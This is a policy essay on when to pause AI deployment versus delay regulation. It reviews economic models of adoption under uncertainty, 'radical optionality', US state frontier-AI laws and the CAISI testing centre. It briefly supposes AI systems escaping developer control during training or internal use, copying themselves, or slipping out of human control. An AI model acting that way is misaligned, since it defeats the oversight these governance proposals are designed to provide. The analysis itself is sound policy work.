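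The calculation so far assumes that the government ends the pause as soon as it learns that the technology is safe. Suppose instead that it is certain to learn the truth but lifts the pause on a safe technology only with probability r. Waiting is then worth 9r, so r must also exceed 8/9 for waiting to be better than deploying now. If learning is uncertain too, the probability of learning multiplied by r must exceed 8/9. A 90% chance of learning and a 90% chance of lifting the pause make waiting worth only about 7.3, which is less than deploying now. Congress's long delay in removing the saccharin label is a reason not to assume that r is close to 1. A pause that expires unless the legislature renews it would help, though it would also end if legislators were distracted.

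### When time alone brings knowledge

In the example, the government learns by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the same assumption in a model of AI adoption. Every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a "disaster". If that happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back.

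Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. Each year without one makes people more optimistic, and μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from the new technology now. On the right, μλ is the chance per year of disaster, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the bracket is what the sector would then permanently lose. Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, ρ is the discount rate, and δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output.

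Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and spread to the others as μ falls. It usually starts slowly and accelerates once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, half the adopting sectors would be stuck with the new technology, and damage is between one and five times output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year. By the formula, the remaining chance of disaster is then about 3%.

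According to the paper, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology grows at 3.8%. Surprisingly, faster growth justifies slower adoption. A faster-growing technology becomes more powerful, so its misuse does more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less and a permanent disaster matters more. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, however, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

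The 60-year figure should not be taken as advice. It arises partly because the 3.8% growth rate is very close to the 4% discount rate. The model breaks down if growth reaches the discount rate, so it cannot represent the 10% growth that Jones considers. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. The model is more useful for showing that rapid progress is not by itself a reason to deploy quickly if it increases irreversible harm as well as benefits.

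Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, as when AI-generated disinformation harms democracy but is profitable for a social media platform. A tax that differs by sector can correct both the timing and the order. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector but cannot change the order, so another option in the paper is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time while firms in other sectors choose freely.

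### When only use reveals the harm

The model assumes that people learn about a disaster at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) changes that assumption and reaches different advice. If a technology is harmful in Gans's model, the probability that people find out equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so they learn nothing when nobody adopts it.

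Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, causes damage of 4 per period if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who could not learn would adopt the technology only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw the technology, immediate full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%. The planner accepts an expected loss at first in return for knowing what to do later. (Gans's 2024 manuscript has a sign error in the formula for this threshold, which would put it at 61%.)

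If the planner cannot withdraw the technology, the advice depends on what they would do without the chance to learn. With the same numbers, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20% would otherwise adopt fully, but should begin at about 69% of full scale. Someone who puts it at 27% would otherwise refuse, but should begin at about 45%. The table shows how being able to learn changes adoption in the first period. In the table, an optimist is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

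| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| By waiting | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

*Economic Policy*'s summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says Gans's finding reverses the precautionary argument. That is right when adoption is reversible, but the summary's conclusion that there is no reason to delay does not hold for an optimist who cannot reverse course. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* reaches a similar result to Gans's for genetically modified organisms, finding that the case for holding back can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces information.

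Gans is concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which resemble those of earlier information technologies. People can often learn things about these harms from real-world use that they can't learn in a laboratory. A test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but finding out whether students stop learning or find new ways to learn takes years of use in schools. Drugs are different, because patients' bodies work in much the same way in a trial as in the clinic.

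For a graver danger, starting with a small trial helps only if it also keeps the harm small. Suppose that, for the earlier technology with a 10% chance of danger, a trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal whether it is safe. If the trial also risks only a tenth of the harm, its expected value is 0.1 × (9 − 10) = −0.1. Deploying fully afterwards, if the technology is safe, adds 9. The total of 8.9 is better than the 8 expected from deploying everywhere at once, and almost as good as learning the truth for free. But if even the smallest trial could cause the whole loss, as releasing a model that copies itself might, the total falls to 0.9 − 10 + 9 = −0.1. This is much worse than deploying everywhere at once, because the trial runs the whole risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit.

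People also have to be able to act on what they learn. Gans recommends developing several kinds of AI at once, so that people can switch if the dominant kind proves harmful. In another paper, Gans argues that rules applied after harm, particularly liability, often work better than restrictions in advance. Such rules can work well when the harm is modest and victims are able to sue. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs many times what it owns, so liability does too little to deter the extreme risks this report covers.

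### A quota when the developer knows more than the regulator

Developers usually learn about their technology before officials do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show that a tax equal to the expected harm fails when developers hold different beliefs that the regulator cannot see. They recommend that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited experiment, then use the results of any experiment to decide whether to release or withdraw the technology.

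*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator in a harder position. A firm develops a technology step by step and cannot undo any step. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm and the regulator start with the same probability of each. The firm learns privately as it proceeds, but the regulator does not know what it will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Whatever probability the firm assigns to harm, it prefers to go further than is best for society at that probability, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm. The regulator can charge the firm an amount that depends on how far it develops the technology.

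The paper looks for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee. For each possible policy, it considers the way of learning that would lead the firm to behave worst from society's point of view, and calculates society's expected payoff in that case. The best policy is the one with the highest such payoff. This applies maximin only to what the firm might learn, while the technology's dangers still have an ordinary probability.

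The first theorem is that a simple policy achieves the best guarantee: a fixed tax on taking part, no extra tax for going further, and a hard quota that the firm may not exceed. Let μ₀ be the starting belief, and U(μ₀, l) and V(μ₀, l) the expected payoffs to the firm and to society if development stops at level l. The quota L* is the level that maximizes

[U(μ₀, l) − U(μ₀, 0)] + V(μ₀, l),

and the tax is U(μ₀, L*) − U(μ₀, 0), which is everything the firm would expect to gain if it learned nothing. The firm's gain counts in the formula because the regulator collects it. If revenue matters little beside the possible harm, the quota moves down towards the level that is best for society alone.

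Learning can only raise the firm's expected gain, so a firm that would pay the tax while expecting to learn nothing will also pay it if it expects to learn. Below the quota, the tax is the same wherever the firm stops, so it does not affect that choice. Since the firm is more eager to continue than society is, any news bad enough to make it stop would make society want to stop too. The regulator therefore benefits from the firm's private knowledge without having to ask for it.

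The quota deals with what the paper calls *weak optimism*. Suppose the firm and society each gain 10 from another step of development if the technology is beneficial, but the firm loses 10 and society loses 100 if it is harmful. The firm will continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, but society would want it to stop if the chance is above about 9%. If the firm estimates a 20% chance from its private evidence, it will continue. The regulator can tell that the firm is optimistic, but not whether its estimate is low enough for continuing to be in society's interest.

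No policy can guarantee the regulator more than the quota and tax do. If the firm learns nothing, no policy can give the regulator more than the maximum of the expression above. The quota and tax deliver that amount in that case, and at least as much when the firm learns something. This result still holds if the regulator is also unsure of the firm's preferences or of how costly it is for the firm to investigate.

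A second theorem shows how other policies can fail. In the worst case, the firm receives either conclusive bad news or no news, and each period without news makes it just optimistic enough to continue. The engineers who took comfort from *Challenger*'s nine successful flights were in a similar position. In some of the paper's examples, society's expected loss without a quota grows without limit as the technology's possible scale increases. A tax that rises in proportion to development may not prevent this, but one that rises steeply enough will.

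A fixed quota would eventually hold back technologies that should go ahead. The paper's third theorem therefore covers the case where the regulator also learns. In that case, the quota with the best guarantee rises or falls with the regulator's own beliefs. The firm's assurances change the quota only if they come with evidence that the regulator can assess.

### A speed limit that the regulator will want to keep

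*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026 version) combines both ways of learning. A firm chooses a level of technology at each date and cannot later lower it. Both the firm and the regulator may learn as the level rises and as time passes, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. One kind of learning may depend on the other, as when a side effect of a large system becomes visible only after several years. The firm's payoff is a convex function of society's, which means that the firm gains disproportionately from success, or suffers less than its share of the harm, or both.

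An *adaptive speed limit* caps the level that the technology may reach by each date. The regulator raises the cap or holds it constant depending on what it has learned, and holding it constant amounts to a pause. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The regulator doesn't tax or subsidize anything below the cap, and a firm that has gone slowly may catch up with it in one step.

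By the first theorem, this policy has the best worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might know and, if the regulator is also unsure of preferences, across all preferences of the assumed kind. The proof again begins with a firm that has no private information. The regulator can then do no better than to steer the technology directly, which sets an upper bound on any guarantee. The harder step is showing that a better-informed firm never makes society worse off under the cap. If the firm stays below the cap, it has either received bad news or wants to wait for more evidence. Stopping early gives up some benefits now but preserves the option of staying small. Society values that restraint at least as much as the firm does, because it stands to lose relatively more from a harmful technology.

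The other theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A policy is *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not replace the rest of it with something that is at least as good in every case it still considers possible and better in at least one. Three things can make a policy fail this test:

- The firm may speed up or stop in order to influence the rules it will face later.
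- The regulator may rule out a possibility that was the only reason for some part of the policy.
- Once the technology has advanced, the regulator may no longer gain from carrying out a threat or promise.

When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that passes the test and also has the best guarantee against uncertainty about both learning and preferences. Any other policy with that guarantee must have the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty, so it could differ only by paying the firm to continue towards the cap. But once development is under way, the regulator would want to remove that payment, because without it a firm that gets bad news would be more willing to stop. The firm can foresee this, so the promise of payment is not credible.

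This matters for r, the chance that officials lift a pause. An agency that raises the cap whenever its own evidence justifies it is doing what it judges best. It is easier to believe that an agency will do this than that it will keep a promise it regrets.

The model can also include time for making the technology safer by giving a harmful technology some chance of becoming beneficial, with a lower chance at larger scales. The same kind of limit is still optimal. The value of that time depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan studies with a model of hazard rates.

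### What the theorems take for granted

The shared starting probability is the hardest assumption for a real regulator to meet. Both papers by Koh and Sanguanmoo allow complete uncertainty about what the firm will learn, but the height of the cap depends on how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. AI experts' estimates of both differ by large factors. A sceptic and an advocate of strict precaution could accept every theorem and still disagree about whether the cap should restrict the firm at all.

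The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology and stop firms from exceeding the permitted level. Training compute is an obvious measure, but capping it would do little to slow gains from computing power used after training. And a national regulator cannot enforce a quota on a developer in another country.

Each model has only one firm, which gives up some benefits when it slows down but does not lose its place to a rival. In a race, a developer with bad news might carry on because it expects a competitor to do so anyway, so the regulator could no longer rely on it to stop voluntarily. The cap would still limit the damage, but setting it correctly would matter more.

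Time-consistency does not protect a policy from politics either. The regulator in the model changes the cap only when its evidence about society's interests changes. Real officials also respond to elections, lobbying and frightening headlines, any of which could lead them to raise or lower the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI training runs was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from developing them. The second reason is good, but the first needs care, because a lack of disasters is also the evidence that leads the weakly optimistic firm in their earlier paper to keep going. They do not propose a level for the cap or say who should set it or how anyone would enforce it.

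### Delaying the rule or delaying the technology

Taken together, these models give different advice for different dangers.

| How people would learn of the danger | They could correct the harm | They could not correct the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Allow deployment and delay strict rules | Expand in capped stages, if a small trial risks only a small harm |
| Through research or time, without use | Allow deployment if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and keep testing | Delay deployment, if learning is likely and the pause will end when it should |
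| In neither way | Decide on present evidence | Decide on present evidence |

"Wait and see" should mean delaying regulation in the top left of the table, where most present uses of AI probably belong. Schools and hospitals will discover many problems only by using the technology, they can usually stop using it, and an early rule may be harder to withdraw than the product. Even there, governments should not delay the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues favour, because without them a government may not learn of problems for years. Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which government prepares to regulate but holds back strict rules.

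Delaying regulation also depends on the government acting once the danger is clear, and on its response working in time. A pause depends on a similar assumption, that the government will lift it once safety is clear. People who doubt either assumption because governments are slow to change course should doubt both.

"Wait and see" should mean delaying deployment when release could do permanent harm and the delay is likely to show whether it would. The government should be able to say what work will be done during the delay and which results would end it. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" partly met this standard by asking laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, but a protocol is not evidence that a system is safe. If no realistic result would end the delay, the proposal is a ban, and its supporters have to defend it as one.

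The step that a government delays must also be the step that creates the danger. Delaying public release does not protect against a system that could escape its developer's control during training or internal use. For other dangers, a narrower delay may be enough. If a model might help people make biological weapons, for example, a government could allow supervised access on the company's servers, learn from how people use the model, and delay only the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

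## Building government capacity before writing strict rules

A government that postpones strict rules must be able to act quickly if the danger turns out to be real. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, put this need at the centre of their April 2026 essay. Under *radical optionality*, governments avoid strict AI rules for now and spend heavily on the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. The argument has four assumptions:

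- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such important civilian and military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

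Winter and Bullock do not defend the ten-year possibility, but it is a modest assumption. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median was 2050, gave answers that imply about a 20% chance that AI will outperform very good professionals at non-physical work before 2039. The assumption about lead time matters more, because a government that could assemble a competent regulator in a month would lose little by waiting until it needed one.

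Winter and Bullock reject a hands-off policy because they do not think governments will leave a technology of great military importance to the market forever. Once governments stepped in, unprepared officials would probably regulate harshly or incompetently. On this view, even a libertarian has a reason to want capable regulators.

Winter and Bullock also reject strict early rules, such as a ban on AI research or licences that require developers to prove their systems safe. They argue that research would continue in authoritarian countries, so restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, and that governments have a poor record of predicting where a technology will go. Since nobody can establish whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. This is close to the habit Keynes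 described of assuming that the future will resemble the past, and the record of past technologies is weak evidence about one that might do permanent harm.

Their last argument is political. In April, they saw no realistic chance of an international ban on frontier AI development becoming law soon, so they argued that people who want a ban should support capacity-building in the meantime.

### Spending that will probably be wasted

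The word "radical" refers to how much a government should put into keeping its options open. One version of the essay sets almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes a milder wording, "an extraordinary amount", in *Import AI 456*. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, the 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over.

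A measure that costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of working breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. To return a thousand times its cost, success would have to be worth $2 trillion. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, a successful measure would have to cut the chance of that loss by 0.02 percentage points to break even, and by 20 points to earn the thousandfold return. Many measures could plausibly achieve the smaller cut, but it is hard to believe that a single reporting scheme or testing centre could achieve the larger one. If the loss is the death of every American, valued at $10 million a life, a cut of about 0.06 points is enough for the thousandfold return.

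The argument also assumes that a failed measure does no harm. Suppose the $100 million measure has a 5% chance of lowering the probability of the $10 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points, and a 6% chance of raising it by the same amount. The measure would then add $100 million to expected losses, on top of its own cost. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, it would add $1 billion. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for a measure only if it is expected to help more than it harms.

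Winter and Bullock accept this condition. They tell governments to be wary of counterproductive interventions, and they apply the argument only to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. But people with different views on AI policy disagree about which measures those are. A government database of developers' security weaknesses, for example, would help officials but could do harm if someone hacked it.

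Political capital is also much scarcer than money. By Winter and Bullock's own count, Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. Legislators who spend a session on hiring rules for AI experts may have to neglect pandemic preparedness, and they cannot recover that time however well the AI spending turns out. The case for spending large sums is therefore stronger than the case for spending almost unlimited political effort.

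### What each measure keeps open

Winter and Bullock recommend measures that they expect will cost taxpayers money but hardly slow developers. Each measure preserves a different option that a government might want later.

| Measure | Later choice that it protects |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure and reports to government | Basing a rule on what developers actually do |
| Whistleblower protection | Acting on a danger that a developer has hidden |
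| Information sharing | Responding jointly with other agencies and allied countries |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Applying an existing rule to a new kind of AI |
| Model testing | Restricting a particular model because of what it can do |
| Security of model weights | Delaying or limiting a model's release |
| Hiring | Enforcing a technical rule soon after passing it |
| Narrow preemption | Letting states act when Congress does not |

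Public disclosure lets academics and campaigners check what developers write, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report safety test results and how they protect model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock would add outside auditors to check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it.

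Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report a violation of the law, so they may not cover someone who reports a dangerous but legal act. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law.

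Developers sometimes hesitate to share safety information with rivals because competition law restricts cooperation between them. Governments could specify what developers may share. Agencies also need secure channels for communicating with each other, which they cannot set up during an emergency.

Updatable definitions matter because legislators often write technical thresholds into laws that are hard to change. The EU let its AI Office decide much of what counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but the law itself specifies that the rules apply to models rather than companies, so developers are often unsure whether modifying a model creates a new one with a full set of duties. Letting an agency choose what the rules apply to solves this problem but weakens democratic control somewhat.

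Once a thief copies a model's weights, the government can no longer limit how that copy is used. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary security standards, which federal agencies could require their contractors to meet, as the Defense Department already does for cybersecurity. These standards would not stop a developer from publishing its own weights.

They consider hiring the most important measure. Private salaries can be many times what a government pays, and official recruitment is slow. They suggest higher pay and a reserve corps of outside experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. A large staff costs money even in quiet years, so legislators may be tempted to cut it.

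### Three state laws

American states have adopted part of this programme. In California and New York, the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois modelled its law on those two.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Usual deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
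| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

All three laws require a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. In Illinois, this duty also begins only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on the state's general protections for people who report violations of the law.

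New York did more to build an institution. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay assessments to cover its costs, according to BillTrack50's summary. This funding leaves the office less exposed to yearly budget fights, but dependent on the companies it oversees. The department also has broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it can respond to some changes in the technology without waiting for the legislature.

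Illinois's main addition is the yearly independent audit. Large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California has a similar rule. The summaries matter because a company may have a dangerous system long before the public can use it. But Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the staff to handle detailed confidential reports securely, and would rather have a federal agency collect them. Whether the summaries help will also depend on whether Illinois has people who can interpret them.

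New York also gave up a rule, passed by legislators in June 2025, that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendments replaced that version with a law built around disclosure, like California's. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of revenue.

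### Government testing bodies

The main American office for testing frontier models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funds for the year at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. Even the larger figure is about a twenty-thousandth of the $310 billion a year that Jones thinks the United States should spend on AI safety.

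The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is almost six times CAISI's by Transformer's count, and roughly ten times by Winter and Bullock's. The two ratios are compatible if only Transformer included the loan, since both then imply a British budget of $90 million to $100 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule on spending limits was an obstacle to a larger sum. Congress is arguing over tens of millions of dollars for a purpose that Winter and Bullock think would justify almost any realistic sum.

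CAISI lacks authority as well as money. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had tested at least one of them but apparently had little influence on the decision. Neither developers nor other agencies are legally required to follow its advice, so it can be competent and still make little difference. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency, and one of its leaders advises the prime minister.

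The Supreme Court has since made it harder for Congress to protect expert agencies from political pressure, ruling 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A reader of a shorter article by Bullock (2026) objected that the ruling makes it very difficult to build the expert staff that radical optionality needs, because the FTC is no longer politically independent.

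The objection is partly right. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions at will, and that Congress can probably no longer prevent this for any commission that writes binding rules or brings cases against companies. Congress therefore probably could not create an independent federal AI commission with those powers. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinctive history, which a new AI agency could not claim.

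The ruling changed less for CAISI, which never had that independence and had lost its director two months earlier. The ruling does not apply to state regulators. Congress can still require a commission to have a quorum, or to approve decisions by a supermajority, which would often take a vote from the minority party. The ruling left open how far the president's power extends over lower officials and civil servants, who would include most of the technical experts that Winter and Bullock want to hire.

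### Which state laws Congress should override

Winter and Bullock think frontier AI should ultimately be a federal responsibility, but that Congress should *preempt* (override) state rules only after deciding what federal policy should be. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock think the moratorium would probably have lasted for years without federal rules to fill the gap, because Congress passes so few laws. They prefer a single bill that preempts state disclosure duties in exchange for creating a federal one.

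The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without going through Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy campaigner Alan Butler argues that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to override state law in this way.

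Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would create federal rules for developers of the largest models and stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. This is close to the exchange that Winter and Bullock favour. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

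Technology companies want a single standard. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

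The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable for broad laws on the use of AI, since states passed 131 AI laws of all kinds in 2025. It is weaker for frontier safety, where three states have adopted similar rules. Davis Wright Tremaine considers these laws a national standard in practice, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes a patchwork.

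A floor preserves more options than a uniform national rule because a state can respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. The drawback is that companies have to follow whichever state is strictest. A temporary override of state laws is a compromise, since Congress would have to reconsider it when it expired. The FRONTIER Act's override would last three years, but at the panel Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

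### Whether a stronger government would misuse its strength

Officials who acquire new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reports, tests and better hiring do not let an agency do anything drastic, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Clark agrees with all their recommendations but warns that a determined government can use a mild power much more forcefully than its drafters intended. A register of frontier models, for instance, would give officials a list of whom to restrict.

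Recent events give Winter and Bullock some support. The administration used existing powers to put export controls on Anthropic's models, with little help from its own testing experts. Keeping an agency uninformed therefore does not stop a government from acting forcefully, and it may make the action worse.

Flexible rules let an agency update a definition faster than a legislature could, especially if it skips the usual public comment period, but they give voters less influence over the result. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off. Their best reply is that an unprepared government might face an emergency with only extreme options left, such as taking over AI development in secret, and slower, more open procedures would be among the first things it abandoned. This argument is convincing for an agency that adjusts a technical threshold, but less so for one that decides whether the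 public may use a technology at all.

They take deliberate abuse most seriously. In their view, the Department of War appears to have misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute, so they do not recommend wider emergency powers. They suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, although someone would first have to develop a reliable test for this. They also prefer measures that help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them, such as building skill in safety testing.

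They acknowledge that their caution has a drawback, because the disasters that worry them most, such as losing control of an AI system, are the ones that call for fast executive action. They also rely partly on White House supervision to restrain overzealous agencies, and that doesn't protect against abuse by the White House itself.

### Private regulators

Some writers think governments could leave most of the regulatory work to private bodies. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI developers. These regulators could pay higher salaries than a government and change their rules faster. Bullock considers radical optionality compatible with these proposals, with Gabriel Weil's plan for strict liability and compulsory insurance, and with Cary Coglianese's plan to require companies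 to manage risks while letting them choose how.

Winter and Bullock argue that private regulation still needs a capable public office. Private regulators that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, so the office has to decide which of them deserve a licence and revoke the licences of those that fail. Companies that agree on a safety standard among themselves also have no legal means of imposing it on a competitor that ignores it.

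A draft federal bill would have CAISI license and supervise independent auditors, and would require each frontier developer to hire one. According to Transformer, however, the developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The audits would give officials information, but someone other than the auditor would need the power to act on it.

### When to use the option, and whether it will last

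Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate once the need becomes clear. They say that most of the preparations will prove redundant if AI progress stalls, and that strong rules may be unavoidable if grave dangers are appearing. They offer no test for the cases between these two easy ones, where the evidence dilemma suggests governments will spend most of their time. Bullock admits that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Without a test agreed in advance, officials can treat each warning as a reason to gather more information. The essay briefly recommends rules that take effect automatically under specified conditions, which might help, but it presents them as a way to keep regulation flexible.

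Some measures in Bullock's article can help before any harm occurs, although another reader complained that none do. A tester can find a dangerous capability before release, and an employee can report one during development. But none of the measures clearly gives an agency the power to stop the release. If CAISI found tomorrow that a model could help novices make a nerve agent, the government would have to persuade the developer not to release it, stretch an existing power to cover the case or wait for Congress to act.

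A government may also need to act before its new capacity is ready. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that this need arises. A regulator that takes four years to build has a 41% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes two years has a 64% chance. Winter and Bullock would reasonably answer that this is why governments should start now. But even the two-year programme would come too late more than a third of the time, so a government that relies on capacity alone is accepting a large risk.

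The AI Futures Project forecasts a 35–65% chance that AI will already have surpassed top experts at virtually all tasks by the period that Illinois's first audits will cover. If the expert panel's later dates are right, Illinois has plenty of time to learn how to audit well. Radical optionality therefore works better as a complete strategy for people who expect the later dates than for people who expect the earlier ones, who also need something faster.

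### The case for binding limits now

Supporters of immediate limits can accept most of Winter and Bullock's recommendations and still reject the advice to wait. Under a disclosure law, the developer largely writes its own safety standard, so it could publish a weak one, follow it and break no rule. New York's original ban on unreasonable risk would have given the state grounds to object.

They can also argue that binding rules help create the capacity to enforce them. If an agency must decide whether a model may go on sale, it has to learn how to test it, developers have to cooperate, and legislators have a reason to pay for the work. CAISI has no such duty, and although its staff is good, its budget stayed flat for three years and officials could ignore it. Under radical optionality, a government should both hold back and prepare, but holding back is much easier, and a government that does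 only that has adopted Thierer's policy by default.

The main reply is that a limit is hard to apply without expertise. Officials who could not measure the risk from a model would have to guess whether it was "unreasonable", and might block safe systems or approve dangerous ones. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the same concern about Europe, which may be regulating without the expertise to enforce its rules. Early mistakes could be hard to reverse.

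Winter and Bullock's political argument has weakened since April. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Lau and colleagues report that a group of business leaders has asked for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. President Trump could veto such a law, but it no longer seems reasonable to assume that only disclosure rules are politically possible.

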